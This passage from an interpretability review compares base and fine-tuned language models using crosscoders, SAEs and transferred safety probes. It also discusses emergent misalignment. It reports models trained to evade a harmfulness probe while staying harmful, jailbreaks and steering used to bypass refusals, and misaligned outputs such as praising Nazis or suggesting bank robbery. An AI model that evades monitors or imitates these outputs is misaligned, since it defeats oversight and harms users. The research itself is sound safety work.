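These percentages measure changes in the number of concepts in a dictionary, so a 32.8% rise in safety concepts does not mean the model behaves safely 32.8% more often. Large percentages can also come from small numbers. If a category had 10 latents in one model and 25 in the other, the rise would be 150%, but the 15 extra latents would be a tiny part of a dictionary of tens of thousands. The result is therefore compatible with Sinha and colleagues' finding that SimPO barely changed the overall geometry of three smaller models.

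The apparent losses are the most useful result for an auditor. Training for answers that people prefer may have weakened features that help the model avoid making things up, and this could easily go unnoticed on a leaderboard of user votes. The next step would be to test whether the SimPO version invents more facts or admits ignorance less often.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

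Reinforcement learning on mathematics often improves a model's performance on unrelated tasks, while supervised fine-tuning on mathematics can make it worse. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the models' features. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B both ways on 47,000 mathematics problems. The reinforcement learning used GRPO and rewarded only correct final answers, while the supervised fine-tuning used full solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B.

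On SciQ, a science benchmark, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 78.5% to 89.5% after reinforcement learning but fell to 51.8% after supervised fine-tuning. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.1% after reinforcement learning and to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

Shi and colleagues trained L1 crosscoders on the models' middle layers using 400 million tokens, half from OpenThoughts (reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1) and half from RedPajama (general text). Most latents had relative norms near 0.5 after either kind of training. After supervised fine-tuning, a substantial number exceeded 0.8 and others approached 0, as if the model had gained many features and lost others. After reinforcement learning, few latents came near either extreme. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same contrast.

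They also trained one crosscoder on the base model and both derivatives together. For each latent j and model m, they calculated a *model attribution score*, which extends the relative norm to three models:

MAS(m, j) = ‖d_j,m‖₁ / (‖d_j,base‖₁ + ‖d_j,SFT‖₁ + ‖d_j,RL‖₁)

Here SFT is the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, RL is the model trained with reinforcement learning, and ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in a vector d. A latent that is equally strong in all three models scores 1/3 for each. If the sums are 0.2 for the base model, 1.4 for SFT and 0.4 for RL, the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the latent belongs mainly to the SFT model. Again, supervised fine-tuning produced many latents that belong mainly to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few.

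The difference may not come from the training objective alone. The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 50 times that for reinforcement learning, and larger steps could change more features under any objective. Given the L1 artifacts that Minder and colleagues identified, some of the "new" features may also be old ones that supervised fine-tuning strengthened.

Shi and colleagues also report that the set of most distinctive features stabilizes early in supervised fine-tuning but keeps changing during reinforcement learning. They compared the 50 most derivative-specific latents at five checkpoints, training a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint. They warn that latents with the same number in two separately trained crosscoders need not match, but they do not explain how they matched latents for this comparison. If reinforcement learning makes hardly any latents distinctive, small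 random differences could also reshuffle the top 50.

### Latents that carry the gains from reinforcement learning

To test which features cause the improvement on other tasks, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning derivative got right. They then selected the latents that were more active in the derivative on these questions across five benchmarks, which left 50 latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

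Setting these latents to zero made the derivatives fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Forcing them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not activate it. On this account, reinforcement learning makes existing features activate more strongly.

The way the questions were selected makes both tests easier to pass. The derivative started with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the derivative's score and raise the base model's. Random guessing would have corrected about a quarter of the base model's answers on four-option questions. The gains on SciQ, 38% and 56%, are clearly higher than that. Gains were no better than guessing on two benchmarks that Shi and colleagues had not used for selecting latents. They were 23%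 and 24% on LogiQA, which has four options, and 28% and 33% on PIQA, which has two, so guessing would correct about half.

Shi and colleagues do not report a comparison with random latents or how many previously correct answers the base model lost. Both would be needed to show that these latents control a general ability.

### On-policy distillation

In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* whether the student acquires the teacher's features. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and they trained it on mathematics with three teachers. They then trained BatchTopK crosscoders with 32,768 latents on the same kinds of text that Shi and colleagues used for theirs.

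Two of the teachers have wider activations than the student, with 3,584 numbers instead of 1,536. Arrows with more entries tend to have a larger sum of absolute values, even at the same ordinary length, so Yu and colleagues divide each sum by the square root of the model's width. Without this correction, an equally shared latent would score about 0.43 for either of these teachers instead of 0.33. Yu and colleagues say a model *dominates* a latent if its corrected score is above 0.5, which means its corrected sum is larger than those of the other two models combined.

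| Teacher | Student's accuracy on competition problems | Teacher's accuracy | Latents the teacher dominates | Frequent latents whose firing rate changed by less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL, 1.5B | 41.6% → 56.6% | 60.5% | 0 | 98.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math, 7B | 41.6% → 49.4% | 71.1% | 42 | 99.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 41.6% → 43.5% | 62.0% | 30 | 99.4% |

The trained student did not dominate any latent in any pairing with a teacher. Its average score on the latents that the larger teachers dominated was 0.19 both before and after training, so training did not shift those latents toward the student.

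The firing rates required a new method, because an ordinary crosscoder calculates one amount per latent from all the models' activations together. In the *swap readout*, Yu and colleagues put the same version of the student's activation into both student inputs, keep the teacher's activation fixed, and repeat this for the other version. Feeding in each version's activation only through its own input could make identical versions look different. Suppose both versions have an activation of 1 and their weighted activations must add up to 10. The crosscoder could learn weights of 5 and 5, or of 9 and 1. With weights of 9 and 1, reading each version through its own weight gives 9 for one and 1 for the other, while the swap readout gives 10 for both.

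This problem may also affect which latents Shi and colleagues selected, because they used separate parts of the encoder for the base model and the model derived from it. The risk is greatest when the two models have very similar activations, which appears to be the case after reinforcement learning.

With the JustRL teacher, many of the latents that changed most fired on words that steer a chain of reasoning. After training, a latent for "Wait" fired 35% less often in the student, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often. Compared with the original student, the teacher used the first latent 34% less often and the second 52% more often. As far as the crosscoder could detect, the student gained 15 percentage points in accuracy mainly by using existing features differently. An auditor should therefore not treat the absence of new latents as evidence that a model has no new capability.

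The results with the other two teachers are less informative because the student learned less from them. The crosscoders explained only about 81% to 82% of the variation in the student's activations, so the unexplained part could contain new features.

### When supervised fine-tuning adds no features

Developers often give the student a short round of supervised fine-tuning before on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues did this for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using 704 correct solutions from the teacher. In a crosscoder trained on the student before and after this fine-tuning, every latent had a relative norm close to 0.5. Shi and colleagues, however, had used the same measure and found many new features after supervised fine-tuning.

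Yu and colleagues suggest that the data explain the result. In their experiment, the solutions came from the teacher that the student later learned from, whereas the earlier study used solutions from a separate, stronger model. But their student also trained on far fewer examples and with LoRA, while Shi and colleagues updated all the weights. The two studies also used different sparsity rules. Any of these differences could explain the result.

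The warm-up raised the student's final accuracy from 17.6% to 22.0%. To find out whether changes in existing features caused this gain, Yu and colleagues calculated how the warm-up changed the latents at each token and added that change to a student trained without it. This raised accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3% in a separately sampled test. Subtracting the change from a student with the warm-up reduced accuracy from 21.9% to 19.2%. Applying the same changes to the wrong latents did not reproduce either effect.

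That control makes this evidence stronger than the evidence from the tests on the reinforcement-learning latents. The effects are still small, and their 95% intervals only just exclude zero (0.5 to 6.0 points for the gain and 0.4 to 5.3 points for the loss).

The evidence on reinforcement learning is more consistent. The JustRL teacher is the student model after reinforcement learning, and it dominated no latents. Minder and colleagues also found no derivative-only latents when they applied BatchTopK to a small reasoning model with additional reinforcement learning. Both results come from a sparsity rule that favours shared latents, but they agree with what Shi and colleagues found using an L1 penalty.

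### Distilled reasoning models

Ordinary distillation on another model's reasoning does seem to add distinctive features. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with derivatives that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. For each pair, they trained an L1 crosscoder with 32,768 latents on 400 million tokens from OpenThoughts and RedPajama.

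Most latents were shared, and the number of latents fell roughly exponentially towards either extreme of the relative norm. The latents most specific to the derivative model included some for self-reflection, where the model doubts its reasoning, and others for checking calculations. Adding one latent's arrow made a distilled model deliberate at great length over "What is 5-1?". Adding another's made it solve a number sequence with much less hesitation.

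The average relative norm was highest for the 14-billion-parameter pair, and Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger distilled models may have more unique features. The evidence is weak because there is only one pair of each size, and the average could also rise if many shared latents became slightly stronger. The dictionary also stayed the same size for larger models, which may have affected which features the crosscoder represented.

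Baek and Tegmark also tried to make the base model correct itself more by steering it with relevant latents, but this failed. Some base-specific latents fired on reasoning too, but they think these merely detect the word "wait". They also removed latents that had relative norms above 0.5 and fired often on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "However". This greatly reduced the distilled model's scores for those words but hardly affected the base model's. The difference is partly due to how the latents were chosen, because a relative norm above 0.5 means the latent's vector is longer in the distilled model, so removing it changes that model more.

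Steering may have failed because the base model lacks a self-reflection feature, as Baek and Tegmark believe, or because it has a related feature that does not yet cause self-correction, as with the backtracking direction in Llama. A new probe trained on the base model could help distinguish these explanations, but Baek and Tegmark did not train one.

### Comparing models from different families

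An auditor may not know which base model a derivative came from, or may not have access to it. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed their divided dictionary, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, to compare models with different architectures. With S as the shared part and E_A and E_B as the parts exclusive to models A and B, the reconstructions, leaving out the offsets, are

ĥ_A = Σ f_j d_j,A, summed over j in S and E_A

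ĥ_B = Σ f_j d_j,B, summed over j in S and E_B

A latent in E_A responds only to model A's activations, and only errors in reconstructing those activations affect its training. An exclusive latent therefore does not have to be useful for both models.

The researchers reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half on web text and half on chats. To check the shared part, they took a sycophancy direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the shared latents to translate it for Qwen3-8B. Steering each model with its version of the direction made both flatter the user in similar ways.

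In the comparison between Llama and Qwen, Qwen had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when this latent was steered positively and gave a more truthful answer when it was steered negatively. Narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to other countries. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts, the main Chinese latent and the American one each had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other.

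The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Suppressing the copyright-refusal feature in GPT-OSS usually made the model invent text rather than reproduce the protected work. GPT-OSS also had a feature that made it identify itself as ChatGPT. The DeepSeek model had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, like the one in Qwen.

That last result shows the main limitation of auditing a model whose base is unknown. DeepSeek made this model by further training a Qwen3-8B model, so it may well have inherited the feature. The comparison with GPT-OSS still classifies the feature as exclusive to the DeepSeek model, because GPT-OSS is not that model's base. Comparing a derivative with several plausible bases would help, since a feature missing from all of them is more likely to come from later training.

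Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for initial screening. The results also varied across five runs, which used different random seeds or exclusive parts of 1%, 3% or 5%. The broad Chinese latent appeared in all five runs, the American latent in four, and the narrower Chinese latents in two or three. Preliminary tests on base models and their own derivatives had problems with "mirror features", which were already known from earlier crosscoders, so comparing a model with its known base still requires a different method.

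### How much the proportions depend on the settings

The studies of derivatives and their bases agree that most latents are shared, but they do not support a common estimate of how many are new. The clearest evidence that the settings matter comes from Gemma 2 2B, where Minder and colleagues found about 24 times as many chat-only latents with an L1 penalty as with BatchTopK. The other studies differ in several settings at once:

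| Study | Sparsity rule | Text | Latents treated as specific to one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Top-K plus L1 penalty | last tokens of UltraFeedback prompts | usually relative norm below 0.4 or above 0.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | L1 penalty | reasoning and general text | relative norm near 0 or 1 |
| Baek and Tegmark | L1 penalty | reasoning and general text | the 100 most extreme at each end |
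| Yu and colleagues | BatchTopK | reasoning and general text | attribution score above 0.5 among three models |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | BatchTopK | web text and chats | set by the architecture |

A latent with a relative norm of 0.6 would be classified as aligned-only in most of Sinha and colleagues' runs, but as shared in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), where the shared range was 0.3 to 0.7 and contained 18,940 latents. That study compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Its results suggest that standard crosscoders overestimate how much two models share when their activations are very different. L1 crosscoders tend to underestimate how much a base model shares with its derivative.

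When Kassem and colleagues reserved less than 20% of their dictionary for shared features, more latents died, especially those meant to capture differences.

None of the studies measures the proportion of repurposed features, and few of the causal tests compare a feature's effects in both models. The closest measure is the swap readout. With the JustRL teacher, about 12% of the latents active at a typical token before or after training were active in only one of the two models. Yet nearly all frequent latents fired about as often after training as before. Some latents may have started firing on different kinds of text, while others may have crossed the firing threshold on similar text, and the totals don't distinguish the two cases.

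To compare training methods fairly, researchers would need to fine-tune copies of one base model with each method until their predictions had moved equally far from the original's. They would then need to train crosscoders with the same settings for every copy, repeating each with several random seeds. Without such a study, the best-supported conclusion is that reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation mostly reuse existing features, while supervised training on another model's reasoning sometimes appears to add more new ones.

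## Whether probes and dictionaries built on the base model still work

If a derivative shares most of its features with its base model, probes and SAEs trained on the base model may also work on the derivative, and auditors would not need new ones for every release. To test this, researchers train a tool on the base model, apply it unchanged to the derivative, and compare it with the same kind of tool trained on the derivative. In most tests, the base-model tool does almost as well as the one trained on the derivative. But it can keep working on a derivative that behaves very differently from the base model, and it is not designed to find features the base model never had.

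### Probes for harmful requests

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes for detecting harmful requests on four base models and two derivatives of each. The derivatives were a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and the base model developer's own chat model.

The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which alarming words appear in both kinds. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, with each safe type in the same group as its unsafe counterpart, then trained on seven groups at a time and tested on the remaining one.

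The probe averages the activations over a prompt's last eight tokens at one layer, rescales each number using its mean and standard deviation in the base model, and computes a weighted sum. The transferred probe kept the probe weights and rescaling from the base model. Tsatsos measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The last column below is the angle between the two models' *safety directions*, which point from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

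| Base model | Probe on base | Derivative | Old probe on derivative | New probe on derivative | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | | chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | | chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | | chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
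| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | | chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

Moving the probe to a derivative changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. These figures slightly overstate how well the probe transfers, because safe and unsafe prompts are easier to tell apart in the derivatives than in the base models. The old probe's AUC was between 0.006 and 0.033 lower than a new probe's. For every derivative except the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, the uncertainty is larger than the change. For the distilled mathematics model, the interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training prompts.

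To see whether a rotation of 30° or more is unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from different ways of dividing the eight prompt groups into two halves. The other three were based on whether a prompt starts with "How", contains a capitalised word after the first, or is longer than the median. Distillation rotated the safety direction slightly more than all 35 group directions in three model families and slightly less in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to rotate many directions by about this much, whether or not they concern safety.

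Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so almost any probe would have passed.

### What a 30-degree rotation costs

A rotation of 30° sounds large, but a probe can lose very little from it. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves with the same spread, and the averages are d′ spreads apart. The AUC is then

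AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Now suppose the two classes form equally wide, round clouds in activation space, and the derivative's safety direction has turned away from the probe's direction by an angle θ. Along the probe's direction, the distance between the averages shrinks by a factor of cos θ while the spread stays the same. The old probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation that a new probe could achieve.

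At 30° this share is 0.87. If a new probe has an AUC of 0.93, its d′ is about 2.09, and the old probe's d′ would be about 1.81, which still gives an AUC of 0.90. Even a rotation of 60° would only halve the separation, leaving an AUC of 0.77.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions that do not affect the probe's score, which depends only on movement along its weight vector.

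This explanation also requires the spread of prompts within each class to differ between directions. Suppose the average unsafe prompt is at (2, 0) relative to the average safe one in the base model, and at (2, 1.15) in the derivative. That is a rotation of 30°, but a probe along the first axis still finds the averages 2 units apart. If the spread within each class is 1 in every direction, a new probe can also use the extra 1.15 and reach a separation of √(2² + 1.15²) = 2.31. The old probe then keeps 2/2.31 = 87% of that separation, which is the fraction expected from the angle (cos 30°). But if the spread along the second axis is 3, the extra 1.15 adds little. The best new probe reaches only 2.04, and the old one keeps 98% of that.

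Another possible explanation is that the new probes fell short of the best possible ones, which made the old probe look better. Each new probe had to learn thousands of weights from about 400 prompts. The pattern also rests on four averages and did not hold consistently for the chat models, and Tsatsos treats it as exploratory.

### Good rankings with bad thresholds

A probe for harmful requests could succeed just by detecting certain words. Tsatsos therefore trained a classifier on short character sequences from the text alone. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, while the base models' probes reached 0.878 to 0.931.

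The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a benchmark of needless refusals. Both had to separate 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. For Llama, the difference was small enough to be chance. The probes still transferred, with scores changing by −0.015 to +0.053, but they were partly detecting alarming language.

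The AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, but a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging them. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A general upward shift in the scores would increase the share flagged without changing the ranking. Thresholds did not carry over between datasets either. On the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

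### Information that chat models withhold

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether chat training removes information that a model refuses to give. They asked the base versions of two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B for values such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They trained linear probes to predict these answers from activations on a neutral sentence that only names the occupation.

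The chat versions usually refuse such questions, so the researchers got answers with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. For many attributes of countries and occupations, the base models' probes predicted these answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models. They often did worse for political figures and invented names, but the chat models' probes frequently did badly there too. The answers are the models' associations and may be false, so the result shows only that many of these associations survive chat training in a form the base models' probes can detect.

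### Dictionaries

A probe needs one property to survive fine-tuning, whereas an SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, made an early test of this on Mistral-7B. They replaced the chat model's activations at layer 16 with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token:

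| Activation used in the chat model | Prediction loss | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1.70 | 100% | 100% |
| reconstruction by the chat model's SAE | 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| reconstruction by the base model's SAE | 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| all zeros | 10.37 | 0% | not applicable |

"Loss recovered" is (10.37 − loss)/(10.37 − 1.70). The two SAEs look almost equal on this measure partly because setting every activation to zero raises the loss so much, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is unrealistic. The gap in explained variance is much wider. The base model's SAE also used more latents per token, 126 against 101.

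These figures exclude a small number of tokens with unusually large activations, mainly line breaks and the marker that opens a text. They made up about 0.2% of the total, but including them reduced the variance explained by the base model's SAE to 32.2%. After further training on only 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, the SAE explained 65.4%, close to the 69.4% explained by an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

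Transfer failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat versions had unusually different weights. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also reports much worse degradation for Gemma-2b than for Mistral-7B. Some individual latents may still have transferred in Gemma.

An SAE trained on a base model can do badly on a fine-tuned version because the model has changed or because the text is unfamiliar. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated these causes in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching the base model's input from web text to chats raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. Overall, the transferred SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models.

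Specialist text can cause the same difficulty even without fine-tuning. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on medical text using unmodified Gemma-2 models. These SAEs explained up to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones. If a general-purpose SAE does badly on a model fine-tuned for medicine, an auditor should therefore run it on the base model with the same medical text before blaming the fine-tuning.

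Whether the base model's SAEs still work can also depend on the layer. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*DLM-Scope*, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens over several passes. In the instruction-tuned version of one, Dream-7B, the base model's SAEs worked almost exactly as well as new ones at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base model's SAE increased the prediction loss much more than the new one did, including while the model was answering instructions. Probes may be less sensitive to depth. When Tsatsos applied a simple difference-of-means classifier at every layer, the largest loss in AUC was 0.030.

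### Feature drift

The simplest explanation for successful transfer is that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this by looking only at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens they calculated two ratios:

- **Explained ratio.** This is the SAE's squared error on the chat activation, divided by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. Results ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the old dictionary captures part of the change.
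- **Intersection ratio.** This is the number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in at least one. Results ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per model, 50 in common would give 50/150 = 0.33.

Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*. Existing features remain useful but fire in different contexts or with different strengths, so drift includes both what this report calls repurposing and some of what it calls reuse. The intersection ratio probably exaggerates the change because, as in Chopra's comparison, a small shift can move latents across the SAE's cut-off.

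Their case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B gives causal evidence. The researchers used the base model's SAE to rank latents by how much more strongly each fired on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two top-64 lists had only five latents in common. The researchers then combined the latents on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the actual refusal direction. Removing the one built from the base model's list left about 70% of responses safe.

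So directions already in the base model's dictionary can control refusal in the chat model. Chat training could still have added a new component, because the better approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves about 74% of that direction's squared length unexplained. The two models also received the prompts in different formats, which may account for some of the difference between the lists.

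### Refusal depends on the training method

The way developers teach a model to refuse affects which components produce the refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that reason about whether a request is safe, and the preference method ORPO.

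In every model, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. Reasoning training gave the most distinctive result. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts rose gradually through the network after reasoning training, but peaked in the later middle layers after the other two methods. The most influential components also changed. In Llama, the dominant component was an attention head in layer 30 after ordinary fine-tuning and the layer-31 MLP block after reasoning training.

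Gemma's behaviour also differed between training methods. It refused 36.0% of harmless but alarming prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.8% after reasoning training. These differences may not all come from the training objective, since ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000.

A probe that detects harmful requests could still work after all three methods, because recognising a harmful request is a different task from refusing it. A tool that predicts refusal is more likely to need rebuilding. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether probes transfer, and given the rotation results, a change of direction alone is not enough to infer that a probe will fail.

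### Probes moved between unrelated models

Models with different bases have no common coordinate system, so a probe built for one doesn't work on another without a translation. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which probes for planted backdoors transferred only between models with the same base. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, built translations by running 600 unlabelled sentences through two models and finding the rotation that best aligned their activations. They tested 30 pairings of six models from four families.

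For properties of the input, such as whether a prompt is unsafe, the translated probes typically kept 94% to 99.5% of a new probe's advantage over chance. They did much worse at predicting sycophancy, defined here as the model changing its answer to agree with the user. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for simpler difference-of-means probes. Part of the drop came from the labels, because the models gave in to the user on different prompts. Fine-tuning can likewise make a derivative behave differently from its base model on the same prompt, so a probe for the derivative's own behaviour needs labels from the derivative.

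More flexible translations matched the activations on ordinary sentences better but transferred the probes less well, so a close match between two models on ordinary text is poor evidence that a probe will work. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a similar kind of map to move dictionaries (SAEs) between language models of different sizes.

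### Probes used as training targets

All these tests assume that nobody trained the derivative to get a good score from the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training models to lower the score of a fixed harmfulness probe moved their activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary, but the harmful behaviour persisted. Updating the probe throughout training greatly reduced the behaviour, and newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness afterwards. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer used the inherited probe, or one like it, in training.

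### What successful transfer leaves open

If an old probe still works, the derivative still represents the property in a form the probe can detect, but the model may no longer act on that property. For example, a model that stops refusing harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning may distinguish them from harmless ones as clearly as before and still answer both. Tsatsos measured no behaviour and ran no causal tests, so the high AUCs don't rule this out.

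Shrivastava and Holtzman looked for evidence that chat models use the information probes detect by asking the models to compare two items at a time, for example which of two occupations has more women. The resulting rankings correlated with the probes' predictions, at above 0.7 for the share of women and average IQ. The researchers conclude that the models actively use this information. But these comparisons also required jailbreaks, and a correlation does not show that the model relies on the direction the probe detects. Removing that direction and repeating the comparisons would be a better test.

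Successful transfer also doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model has features the base model lacked. An old probe detects only the property it was trained on. An old SAE has a fixed dictionary, so a new feature either ends up in the reconstruction error or activates latents that don't fit it well. As with crosscoders, a small or rare feature adds very little to the average error. The SAE trained on the Mistral base model already left 39% of the chat model's variance unexplained, so such a feature could easily go unnoticed.

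The same limit applies to studies that use one dictionary to follow a model through training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies a fixed SAE to every checkpoint and defines a latent's drift as its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start. Using the same SAE throughout avoids having to match latents between separately trained dictionaries, but a feature that first appears during training has no latent of its own to follow.

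### Checking an inherited probe

Before relying on an inherited probe, an auditor can run it on the base model and the fine-tuned model with the same labelled prompts. These should include ordinary text, text from the fine-tuning domain and harmless prompts with alarming words. The fine-tuned model should receive them in the format its users will use, which Tsatsos did not do when testing chat models. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and an AUC near 0.9, the margin of error is about 0.04, so an auditor who uses fewer prompts could miss a substantial drop in AUC.

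The auditor should also train a new probe on the derivative and a classifier on the text alone, and test both on prompts not used in training. This adds little work once the labels exist, and Alpman and Altun say that retraining is usually preferable when the original labelled texts are available.

| Result on the derivative | What to do |
|---|---|
| old and new probes perform equally well, and both beat the text classifier | keep the old probe and set a new threshold |
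| only the new probe beats the text classifier | replace the old probe |
| neither probe beats the text classifier | try other layers, and do not use either probe as a monitor in the meantime |

The new threshold should come from harmless prompts like those the fine-tuned model will receive. The auditor could, for instance, set it at the score that 5% of these prompts exceed, then measure how many harmful prompts score above it. Alpman and Altun found that a threshold based on harmless prompts from a different source gave too many false alarms.

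Finally, the auditor should remove the probe's direction from the derivative's activations and check whether the derivative's refusals change more than they do after removing random directions. If they don't, the probe may still be useful for flagging requests, but its score should not count as evidence that the derivative will refuse them.

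## When narrow training changes behaviour everywhere: emergent misalignment

A fine-tuned model can behave very differently from its base model even when it keeps most of the base model's features. The best-studied case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Most of the evidence suggests that the training changes when existing features fire, which then changes the model's behaviour.

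### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 counted as misaligned. By this measure, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

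Two control datasets help identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Since the second control contained the same insecure code, Betley and colleagues suggested that the model generalises from the malicious intent that the original answers imply.

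The contrast is weaker in some smaller models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions of the insecure code. The model gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on the original version and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, counted 97 misaligned answers from Gemma-2 2B after training on insecure code and 56 after training on secure code.

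Training on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports producing it in GPT-4o by fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model trained on wrong car-maintenance answers was asked for ten quick ways to make money. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

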